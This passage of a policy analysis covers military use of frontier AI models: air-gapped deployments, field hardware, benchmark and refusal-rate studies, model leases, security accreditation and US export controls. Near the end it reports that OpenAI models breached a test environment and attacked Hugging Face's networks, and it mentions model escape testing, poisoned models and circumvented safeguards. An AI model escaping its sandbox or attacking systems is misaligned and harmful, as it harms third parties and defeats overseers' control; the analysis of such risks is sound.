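The Google and Microsoft cases show that a large supplier will act on its principles even against an important customer. But they are only two cases out of thousands of defense contracts, and both companies kept working for armed forces afterward. News outlets are more likely to report a withdrawal than years of uneventful service, so a buyer cannot use these cases to estimate how often a supplier is likely to withdraw.

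SpaceX's conduct fits the lesson about ethics policies less well. If the account of the Kherson order is correct, Musk acted on a private judgment about nuclear war, and no written policy would have warned Ukraine. A supplier may also act under its own government's orders. The White House may have limited Starshield, and the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States sanctioned him. A buyer that chose suppliers only for their permissive policies would still face both risks.

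Most of these companies ran the services they restricted. Averre contrasts a satellite connection with a tank, because an army can own the terminal but the network's owner still decides where and how the connection works. An AI model on a developer's servers resembles the satellite connection. Losing a hosted model could be harder to recover from than losing cloud storage. Unit 8200 could copy its recordings to another company's servers, but a customer cannot copy a hosted model and would have to adapt its software to a different one.

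The comparison fails for a model copy on an air-gapped network, which the developer can't monitor or cut off. Microsoft had records of how much storage the Israeli ministry consumed and which services it used. Without such records, a developer would have to rely almost entirely on the customer's honesty or on leaks to the press to learn how its model was used.

Google's exit from Project Maven is the closest precedent for a developer withdrawing after it has delivered a model, because the Pentagon kept software it could use but lost Google's future work. A developer that disapproved of how an agency used its model could likewise finish the contract and withhold the next version.

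## Frontier models on classified and disconnected networks, 2023 to 2026

Armed forces have practical reasons to run a model without its developer, apart from any dispute over usage policies. Security rules keep classified data off public networks even in peacetime, and in a war an enemy can destroy a data center or the link to it. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) gives both reasons on behalf of EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for soldiers' own devices. An enemy may also jam a radio link or cut a cable. A ship may stop transmitting to hide its position, and a submarine may be out of contact for weeks. Even a working satellite link adds delay. Running a system when links are denied, disrupted, intermittent or limited (DDIL in military usage) is called disconnected operation.

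*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes intelligence analysts who compare features in an image with technical manuals hundreds of pages long, on networks that bar outside computers. The paper proposes a system that finds the relevant passages and passes them to a model on the same network. The system has to run fully offline, trace each answer to a source and leave a human accountable.

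By November 2025, suppliers had put large models into isolated data centers, and smaller ones ran on laptops. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) was therefore out of date when it argued that month that large language models could not run locally. It concluded that NATO would need a private cloud comparable to Microsoft's or would have to rely on commercial data centers in the region.

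### From top secret clouds to the field

Microsoft began work on a top secret version of OpenAI's technology about 18 months before it had a version to show, according to Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'* (2024). On May 7, 2024, Microsoft announced that GPT-4 was running in Azure Government Top Secret, an air-gapped cloud. A Microsoft executive told Fortune (2024) that this was the first time a major language model had operated fully separated from the internet. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reported that Pentagon staff still had to wait for accreditation.

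After an eight-month wait, Microsoft (2025) announced on January 16, 2025, that the service had been authorized under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' security standard. By then the service offered the newer GPT-4o, according to DefenseScoop. In early February, the Pentagon's information systems agency authorized it for Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's category for secret data. Microsoft could then sell OpenAI's models at every US classification level.

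Google won approval for its isolated cloud before it put its best models there. In 2024 the government authorized the system for secret and top secret intelligence work and for top secret defense work, according to Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*. Google made its Gemini models generally available on the air-gapped system on August 27, 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported. It later announced Impact Level 6 authorization for both the cloud and a Google Cloud appliance for field use. Units can therefore handle secret data on the appliance, but a large model may not fit on it.

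The Pentagon's new AI strategy, released in January 2026, called for more computing power at remote and tactical sites and for giving about three million personnel access to leading models at several classification levels, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on classified networks. Anthropic, by then in dispute with the Pentagon, was not among them. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, the latter a semi-official label for more sensitive networks. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the eight companies were still finalizing details, so the announcement does not establish that all eight had working systems.

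### Inside an air-gapped deployment

Google's public manuals describe how a supplier installs and maintains a system it cannot reach remotely. Google first surveys the site for space, power and cooling, and a manufacturer ships the racks of equipment. Because the isolated network cannot download anything, someone downloads the software on a connected computer and carries it in on a portable drive. Staff inside then check the software for damage in transit by calculating a checksum, a short string derived from a file's contents, and comparing it with the expected one, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*.

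Updates to the field appliance follow a similar route, which Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* sets out command by command:

1. A technician downloads the update to a laptop and uses Google's public key to check its digital signature.
2. The technician copies the files to a USB drive, carries them into the isolated environment and checks the signature again.
3. An administrator signs in, obtains the roles needed for an upgrade and starts it with a single command.
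4. The appliance runs preliminary checks, copies the new files into a local registry, and updates its operating systems, network switch and storage in sequence.

These instructions cover the platform's software. Model weights are files too, so staff can carry and check them in much the same way, although a large model may fill hundreds of gigabytes. Each new version also needs security approval. Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that approval for the Army's main network does not extend to disconnected devices in the field.

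A valid signature proves that the files came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody altered them on the way. It doesn't show how the model behaves, so a "poisoned" model of the kind the government's lawyers feared from Anthropic would pass the check.

Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists three groups that run the installed system. Infrastructure operators maintain the hardware, install updates and respond to security alerts. Platform administrators decide who has access. Application operators, including machine learning engineers, deploy models and build services on them.

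Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* states that Google, a partner company or both may operate the infrastructure, and that the customer can specify the staff's citizenship and clearances. An air gap therefore ends the supplier's remote access but may leave its employees on site. They could shut down a server by hand, but they would do so in front of the customer and under its security rules.

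The system keeps audit logs of what Google Cloud calls "who did what, where, and when". In April 2026 Google also announced a gateway that logs every request to a model (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). A customer that kept these records could reconstruct how its staff had used a model.

The air-gapped product needs no connection to Google, so any information Google gets back has to go through people. An operator might report a fault, ask for technical help or supply usage totals for an invoice. On a classified network, someone would first have to remove any classified information, so Google might learn that its model fails on long documents without seeing any of them.

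A customer that owns the server may still lack a readable copy of the model's weights. According to an account on longform.social, the chief executive of Cirrascale, which resells Google's system, said that Gemini is stored in the server's memory, not on a hard drive, and that the server turns itself off if it detects an intrusion. If that is right, a laboratory with such a server could use the model for years but could not move it to other hardware or retrain it.

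### What fits on a field device

The main limit on a model in a vehicle or a soldier's pack is memory. A device has to hold all the model's parameters, another word for its weights, and the space they take is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter. They can then shrink a model by rounding each parameter to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. A model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 gigabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter and 2 gigabytes at 4 bits.

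| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 40 GB | 20 GB | 10 GB |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 794 GB | 397 GB | 199 GB |

These figures are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing. A gaming laptop with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory can run the smallest model easily and the middle one at 4 bits. The largest would not fit on a dozen such laptops even at 4 bits. It uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text. This reduces computation but not the memory required, because the next fragment may need different parameters.

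The largest model would fit on the kind of server that Google Cloud requires for one on-premises version of Gemini. That server has eight NVIDIA H200 processors with a combined 1,128 gigabytes of memory, and six 2,800-watt power supplies. It could be installed on a ship or in a headquarters but not carried by a foot patrol.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what an army loses by choosing a small model. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and asked for a course of action. Military law experts wrote the scoring rules, and three AI models applied them. Those three were also among the nine tested, so the top rankings are somewhat suspect. A comparison within the Qwen family avoids that problem, because no Qwen model was a judge.

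In urban scenarios, the large Qwen model scored 0.63 out of 1 for decision quality, and the small one scored 0.13. Across all scenarios, the large model complied with the law of armed conflict at 79 percent of the points where a legal constraint applied, compared with 38.5 percent for the small one. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these sites were protected.

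Quantization made the small models worse. At 4 bits, the small Qwen model's legal compliance fell to 14.5 percent, while its decision quality, already poor, fell only from 0.19 to 0.15. It still took an average of 20 seconds to answer, far longer than the five-second tactical limit Li and colleagues set. They did not quantize the large models, so the results do not show whether a large model would lose as much.

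EdgeRunner's results are much more favorable to small models. FitzGerald and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents. They compared it with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading cloud model, on four sets of questions about infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. They tested each model at three levels of reasoning effort, for 12 comparisons in all. The small model won three, lost two and tied seven. It could also run on an ordinary laptop, since the original gpt-oss-20b produced about 23 tokens (word fragments) a second on a MacBook Air.

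A tie here means only that the test could not distinguish the two models. On the 142-question cyber set, at medium effort, EdgeRunner's model made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant. EdgeRunner also wrote the tests and keeps them private, citing national security, though US military members and civil servants may ask to audit them.

Both studies can be right. EdgeRunner's model was five times the size of the small Qwen model and was trained on the kind of material the test covered. A soldier who asks for the correct dose of a drug needs a fact from a manual, which a small model can learn or look up. Deciding whether to attack a building near a hospital requires weighing many facts at once, and small models did that badly. A navy might therefore keep a small model on each boat for maintenance and medical questions, and send harder questions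 to a server on a larger ship when the link works.

### How often models refuse military questions

A model's refusals are harder to correct on a disconnected network because the developer cannot adjust the service remotely. Published refusal rates vary widely, mainly because researchers asked very different questions.

The highest figures come from another EdgeRunner paper, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse. The company tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions. Software searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't", and a judge model then sorted the flagged answers into refusals, evasions and admissions of ignorance.

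Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 percent of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 33.5 percent and returned nothing for another 12.8 percent, probably because a filter outside the model blocked the answer. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, had the lowest refusal rate of the public models, at 25.8 percent. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models fail soldiers, but its own 20-billion-parameter model refused 96.7 percent. The untuned gpt-oss-20b had refused 97 percent, so training on 1.6 million military records barely changed the refusal rate.

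In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. The highest refusal rate was only 1.7 percent. They had screened the questions to avoid violent content, and the models only had to choose A, B or C. Even so, terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger some refusals.

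GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the WARBENCH scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 percent. The small Qwen model refused 0.7 percent, but its decisions broke the law far more often than those of either larger model. A buyer that chose a model only for its low refusal rate could end up with one that approves unlawful attacks. The refusals also followed no clear legal principle. The three closed commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union.

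None of these studies measures how often a model refuses in ordinary use. EdgeRunner picked questions that models were likely to refuse, while ARMOR's questions resembled those on a law exam. The closed models in all three studies were commercial versions, and a version built for classified work, such as Claude Gov, may behave differently.

### Expiring keys and leases

A developer can keep some control over a delivered model by requiring the server that runs it to stay in contact. Google does this with the connected version of its on-premises system, which is a separate product from the air-gapped one. The server continually sends Google proof that it is running approved software, a process called remote attestation. According to Google Cloud, if the connection fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines that hold the model shut down until the connection is restored.

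The check makes it harder for someone who steals the server to use the model elsewhere. On a battlefield, however, an enemy able to jam the link for a little over half an hour could stop the model, and the unit would be unable to contact Google for help.

A key with an expiry date avoids the need for a constant connection but can expire while the model is still needed. If a destroyer leaves port for seven months with a key that is valid for six, the model stops working for the last month, wherever the ship is and whatever it is doing. The device also needs a reliable clock, because a user could otherwise keep an expired key working by setting the date back.

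The simplest remedy is a long lease. If the destroyer's key lasted 18 months and the navy renewed it before every departure, the ship would return with 11 months to spare. The developer could still decline to renew, but the navy would have months to find a replacement. The drawback is that if someone discovered a dangerous fault just after the ship sailed, the lease would not stop the model for a year and a half.

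A lease that the customer renews locally would allow a faster stop. The defense ministry would hold the signing key and give each device permission to run the model for, say, 60 days. Any base or ship with a renewal server could extend the lease without contacting the developer. The model on a captured drone would stop working within 60 days, as would a forgotten copy in a contractor's laboratory. The ministry could halt the model everywhere, even on devices it could not find, by no longer renewing leases. A unit cut off from renewal servers for longer than 60 days would lose the model unless its commander had a sealed emergency code to extend the lease.

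Local renewal takes the developer out of the decision, as many defense buyers want. As a compromise, the developer could license the ministry's renewal server for two years at a time, and the ministry would issue the 60-day leases. The developer could then end the arrangement only slowly and with ample warning. This would address buyers' fear of losing a model during an operation, but not the objection that a private company should have no say over lawful military use.

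These leases, like any expiring key, work only while the weights stay encrypted inside sealed hardware. That hardware might keep out a thief or a careless contractor, but a government with its own weapons laboratories and unlimited time with the machine might well break it open. A developer would still need a contract that forbids the government from trying.

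## Security accreditation and the delay of model updates

A developer decides what its next model will do, but needs a government official's approval before the model can run on an agency's network. In the US, an agency may not operate a system until this official formally accepts its security risk by granting an authority to operate (ATO). The requirement is much older than today's AI models and is meant to guard against bad software from any supplier. Developers now release models faster than some parts of the government can approve them.

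### How an agency approves a system

Federal agencies follow the Risk Management Framework. The system's owner first judges how much harm a leak, a corrupted record or an outage would cause. That rating determines which security controls the system needs, such as encryption, limits on who may log in, and records of what users do. The owner puts the controls in place, and an assessor tests them and lists the weaknesses. A senior manager, the authorizing official, then decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. The official may grant the authorization to operate (ATO), attach conditions or refuse, and may withdraw it later if monitoring reveals a greater risk.

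The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration runs, lets agencies share one body of security evidence, so a company that sells a cloud service to 50 agencies doesn't have to repeat the whole security review 50 times. Each agency still decides for itself whether to authorize the service. ChatGPT Enterprise passed in April 2026 at FedRAMP's Moderate level, which covers sensitive but unclassified information that the government controls. OpenAI (2026) told agencies that they could review its evidence "without starting from scratch".

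The Pentagon adds its own impact levels for cloud services. Vincent (2026) explained in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Impact Level 5 is the highest level for unclassified data, one below the level for secret data.

These approvals all concern a system's security. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* pointed out that Level 5 accreditation does not establish which model is more accurate or better suited to a task. A logistics officer, for example, cannot infer from accreditation that a chatbot calculates fuel loads correctly.

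### What happens when the model changes

An ATO covers the system that the official examined. Under the federal definition, quoted in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, a change is significant if it is likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture" of the system. A cloud provider must disclose such a change so that the official can weigh the risk.

FedRAMP's current rules, published in June 2026, still give providers a good deal of freedom. *Significant Change Notification* (2026) classes a new model in an already approved AI service as an "adaptive" change, as long as it does not expose agency data to new services. Many operating system upgrades belong to the same class. The provider installs the model, checks that the service still works and is securely configured, and has 10 business days after finishing to notify its customers.

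A "transformative" change, such as a new AI feature that handles agency data differently (perhaps by training on it), requires more notice. The provider must announce its initial plans at least 30 business days ahead and its final plans at least 10 business days ahead. In an emergency, it may make either kind of change first and send the paperwork afterward.

Most of these rules require notice rather than permission. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* states that providers can make most significant changes without advance government approval, and that authorizing officials should account for the risk. An agency's staff might therefore use a new model for two weeks before the notice arrives. The provider also classifies each change, though it must keep records that FedRAMP can inspect. A new model could be much better than its predecessor at breaking into computers and still count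 as an adaptive change, because the agency's data still goes to the same servers.

The arrangement makes new models available to agencies quickly. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on July 9, 2026, and offered them to federal customers a day later under its existing authorization, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services made them available to its staff in late July, so the agency accounted for most of the wait.

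The Pentagon keeps more of the decision for itself. Besides the tests of each new Claude model on its classified systems, it has a separate approval process for GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial AI tools to military and civilian staff. According to a former defense official cited in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the computing environment while the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The official called the process "arduous".

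### How long approval takes

Reliable measurements of approval times are scarce. In April 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, said that software approval took months or years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authorization to Operate*. Hunt, who had taken software through the process in several military services, gave the same range in *The Pentagon’s software approval process is broken. Here’s how to fix it* (2025). In a survey cited in sponsored content in Defense One (2026), federal technology managers put typical waits at 12 to 18 months or longer, and none reported a wait of less than six months. The survey figures deserve some caution because they come from an advertisement.

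For two AI services, both the announcement date and the date of authorization or opening are public. Microsoft announced GPT-4 on its top secret cloud in May 2024 and received authorization eight months later. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on February 9, 2026. *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported the company's forecast in June, but the service opened on August 31, 203 days after the announcement. Both periods cover the first approval of a whole service, and the second includes the work of building it. A new version of a model already in place should take less time.

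Buying through a cloud partner may add a further delay. GPT-5.4 reached federal users of Amazon's government cloud in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*. OpenAI had been offering agencies the newer GPT-5.5 directly since April. Commercial negotiations could explain that gap as easily as security reviews could.

### How far behind an agency falls

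Suppose a developer releases version 1 of a model on January 1 and a new version every two months, which is roughly OpenAI's recent pace. OpenAI was offering agencies GPT-5.5 in late April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra by September 10, the date of its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026).

One agency approves each version in 30 days, while another takes seven months, about as long as ChatGPT took to reach GenAI.mil. Both agencies start reviewing each version the day it comes out and can test several at once.

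| Date | Newest version | In use with 30-day approval | Versions behind | In use with seven-month approval | Versions behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | 2 | 1 | 1 | None | – |
| Mid-April | 2 | 2 | 0 | None | – |
| Mid-August | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mid-September | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Mid-October | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Mid-November | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The faster agency is up to date about half the time and one version behind the rest. The slower one has no model until August 1 and then alternates between three and four versions behind. Once an agency is receiving versions regularly, its average gap is easy to work out:

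average versions behind = approval time ÷ time between releases

With a new version every two months, the slower agency's seven-month delay puts it 3.5 versions behind. A delay of 12 to 18 months, as in the survey, would put an agency six to nine versions behind.

An agency that could test only one version at a time would fall further behind. It would finish testing version 1 on August 1, skip to version 4, the newest by then, and finish testing that on March 1 of the following year. At the end of February it would still be running version 1, with version 7 already on the market.

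### Attempts to speed up approval

The oldest remedy is reciprocity, in which one part of the government accepts another's security assessment. The Department of Defense's 2019 plan, *Primary Recommendation B3*, called for a way to reuse authorizations to operate (ATOs) across the services. By 2021 the department's chief information officer required its components to use reciprocity, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2021). Congress reinforced the policy in the defense act for fiscal 2025, according to the technology reseller Carahsoft's *Modernizing the Department of Defense’s Authorization to Operate Process For Agility*.

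The repeated instructions suggest that officials were not following them. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had not fully carried out 13 recommendations from its advisory boards on software, Defense One (2023) reported. The boards' recommendations had covered reciprocity, among other subjects. Even the managers in the 2026 survey who used reciprocity reported waits of at least six months. An official who accepts someone else's assessment takes responsibility for a risk they did not examine and gets little credit if all goes well.

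Under continuous authorization, an official approves how a team builds and monitors software, and the team can then release updates without a new authorization to operate (ATO) each time. This works better for ordinary programs than for models, because automated tools can scan each change to a program for known flaws, but scanning a model's new weights won't show how its behavior has changed.

FedRAMP has gone furthest in replacing documents with automated evidence. Under its 20x program, announced in March 2025, a provider demonstrates its security through automated checks and continuing reports on how the service runs. ChatGPT Enterprise received its Moderate authorization through 20x. Arrington announced a similar fast track for Pentagon software in 2025, with AI tools to help with the review.

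In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. He made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. He also listed ATOs among the "blockers" to eliminate and created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Lee, Barna and colleagues, in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, noted that the fiscal 2026 defense act requires a security framework for certain AI systems, and they expected the Pentagon to carry out such statutory duties in a way that favors speed.

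The deadline could also weaken developers' leverage over government buyers. Once a model is on an isolated network, a developer's main leverage is withholding new versions. If the speed of updates decides who wins contracts, as Holland & Knight thought it might, a developer that withholds a version is more likely to lose business.

Results so far are mixed. GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with only Google's Gemini. Pentagon officials agreed to add xAI's Grok at around the same time, but it arrived on August 31, 2026, together with ChatGPT, both cleared for Level 5. The Pentagon went from one supplier to three in under nine months, which is quick by the standards of the survey. But Hegseth's target is for new versions, so launching a service does not show that the Pentagon can meet it. A fairer test is how soon GenAI.mil users get each new OpenAI model. At civilian agencies, a day has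 been enough when the developer runs the service and the approval already covers new models.

### What the delay does for safety

A waiting period gives the customer a chance to catch a bad model, because staff can check the files, test the model and see what other users discover. Nextgov/FCW reported that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was among several OpenAI models that carried out an automated attack on the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after a breach from a test environment. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said on July 23 that companies which approached security that way did not belong in the federal market. By then agencies had been able to use the model for almost two weeks. The attack does not prove that the version sold to agencies was dangerous, but the one-day handover gave them no time to find out. The NSA looks for this kind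 of failure when it searches for ways a model might escape.

The delay also applies to corrections. Suppose version 2 in the example repairs a dangerous fault in version 1. Unless someone intervened, the slower agency would install version 1 in August, five months after the developer had fixed the fault, and wait until October for the repair. The faster agency would have the repair by the end of March. While waiting, an agency could block the riskiest requests with a filter or restrict who may use the model. Its authorizing official could also approve the repaired version after a shorter test. FedRAMP's emergency rule allows an immediate fix on a service that the developer runs, but on an air-gapped network someone still has to carry in the new weights.

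Hegseth argued in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The example gives him some support, because a slow process can leave soldiers with a model whose faults are already public. But the better argument for speed is that much of a seven-month wait may not be spent on testing. An agency that kept a standing set of tests and ran them the day a model arrived could be faster and more careful. If the Pentagon met the deadline by waiving tests, it would get new faults sooner as well as fixes.

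Slow approval can also keep a model in use after its developer has retired it. If the developer in the example supported each version for a year, the agency that tests one version at a time would run version 1 for two months without support. Anyone who had learned to trick the public release of version 1 could use the same methods against the agency's copy, and the developer would no longer be working on a defense.

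Agencies have the opposite problem with a service that the developer runs. During 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* offered agencies the latest family of models and stated that "legacy models are not available". An agency using it could not keep an older model, even one it had spent months testing and trusted more than the replacement.

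## United States control over AI deployed by foreign governments, 2024 to 2026

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during fighting. Three months later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop serving its two newest models to foreigners, and the company switched them off for everyone the same day. The US government wants to keep the power to cut off AI that other countries use, but it won't accept its own suppliers having that power over the AI it uses. It has sought this power mainly through export controls, which require a company to get a license before it sends certain goods or technology abroad.

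### Microsoft's assurances on G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Microsoft (2024) said an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" would govern the security of their joint work. Despite its name, this was a contract between the two companies, which they drew up in close consultation with both governments. Each company had to give security assurances to its own government, but the United States and the UAE had no direct agreement on sensitive technology, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). The companies had not yet settled how to protect model weights.

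The US government therefore had no treaty to enforce, but it controlled the supply of chips. It delayed approval because it feared the technology would reach China, and cleared the chips only in December 2024, as Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) reported. G42 promised to remove equipment made by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, and sold its stakes in Chinese firms. The sale may have been a smaller concession than it looked, because the stakes reportedly went to a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, whose private investment firm is G42's parent company.

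### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to replace such case-by-case bargaining with a worldwide system. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced chips and created the first US export control on model weights, which applied to certain advanced models whose developers had not published the weights.

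On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Industry and allied governments had protested the rule. BIS did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026, so for 18 months companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

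### The Gulf agreements and the export program

President Trump went back to individual deals. During his May 2025 visit to the Gulf, the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centers, and the UAE promised to protect American technology from diversion. In November, Microsoft said it had won a license to ship more Nvidia chips to the UAE after working to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025). The Commerce Department then allowed G42 and the Saudi state-owned company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

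The Biden and Trump administrations differed less than the repeal suggests. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, traces Trump's Gulf policy back to Biden's, which supported the G42 partnership while tightening chip controls. Under both presidents, the Gulf states received chips in batches, and each new license gave Washington a chance to make further demands.

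The UAE now depends on the United States for far more than chips. The government of Abu Dhabi signed a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and a G42 subsidiary for a cloud system to handle 11 million government interactions a day, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi signs sovereign cloud deal with Microsoft and G42*. The partners call it a sovereign cloud, a term for a system whose data foreigners cannot read and whose operation they cannot cut off or control. But if the US government ordered Microsoft to suspend its part of the service, ordinary government business could stop.

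Trump's executive order of July 2025 on exporting American AI offers other countries a similar bargain. It set up a program in which groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and security measures, and the US government helps finance those it selects. A buyer that takes a whole package has American suppliers at every level, all of which must obey US export law, although the order itself gives the government no new power to switch anything off.

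### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security. Lutnick's letter covered two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explained that they are the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was available to a limited group.

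The order required Anthropic to get a license before giving access to either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The government was reportedly worried that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards and could use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said the letter it received at 5:21 p.m. that day did not include details of the government's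 concern.

On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions would get access (*US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, South China Morning Post, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

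These events also gave the US government a say in which foreign governments could use the strongest models. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the model launched. The June 12 order made no exception for allies, so under its terms the institute would have needed a license to keep using the model, just as a Chinese ministry would. Anthropic described the partners approved on June 26 as US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI, also at the government's request, initially limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and shared their details with the government. A foreign ministry that wanted early access to either company's model that month therefore depended on the US government not objecting.

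The influence was informal and short-lived. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, and the executive order of June 2 set up only voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on new models. Still, developers that have seen the government shut down a rival's product overnight have good reason to cooperate.

### The rules since November 2026

The current rules, which took effect on November 19, 2026, are mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, had been suspected of selling them access to such chips. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*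 (2026), the new rule narrows that position without abandoning it.

The rule requires a chip seller to get a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H200 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, or 95 of the eight-chip servers that run one on-premises version of Google's Gemini. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data center that bought its chips for local customers may need a license before it takes on a large Chinese customer.

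BIS also restored earlier license requirements for chips going to several groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips would be diverted. Sales in those five countries to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, although sellers must report them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier therefore needs a license to sell advanced chips to Thailand's defense ministry, but an American cloud company can usually import them to Bangkok without one and rent the computing power to the ministry. This encourages foreign governments to rent computing power, which is easier to cut off than chips they own.

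The same rule removed the export category for model weights. Developers no longer face a general license requirement for sending weights abroad, but the government could still send an individual letter to a developer, as it did to Anthropic.

### Bills to check where chips are

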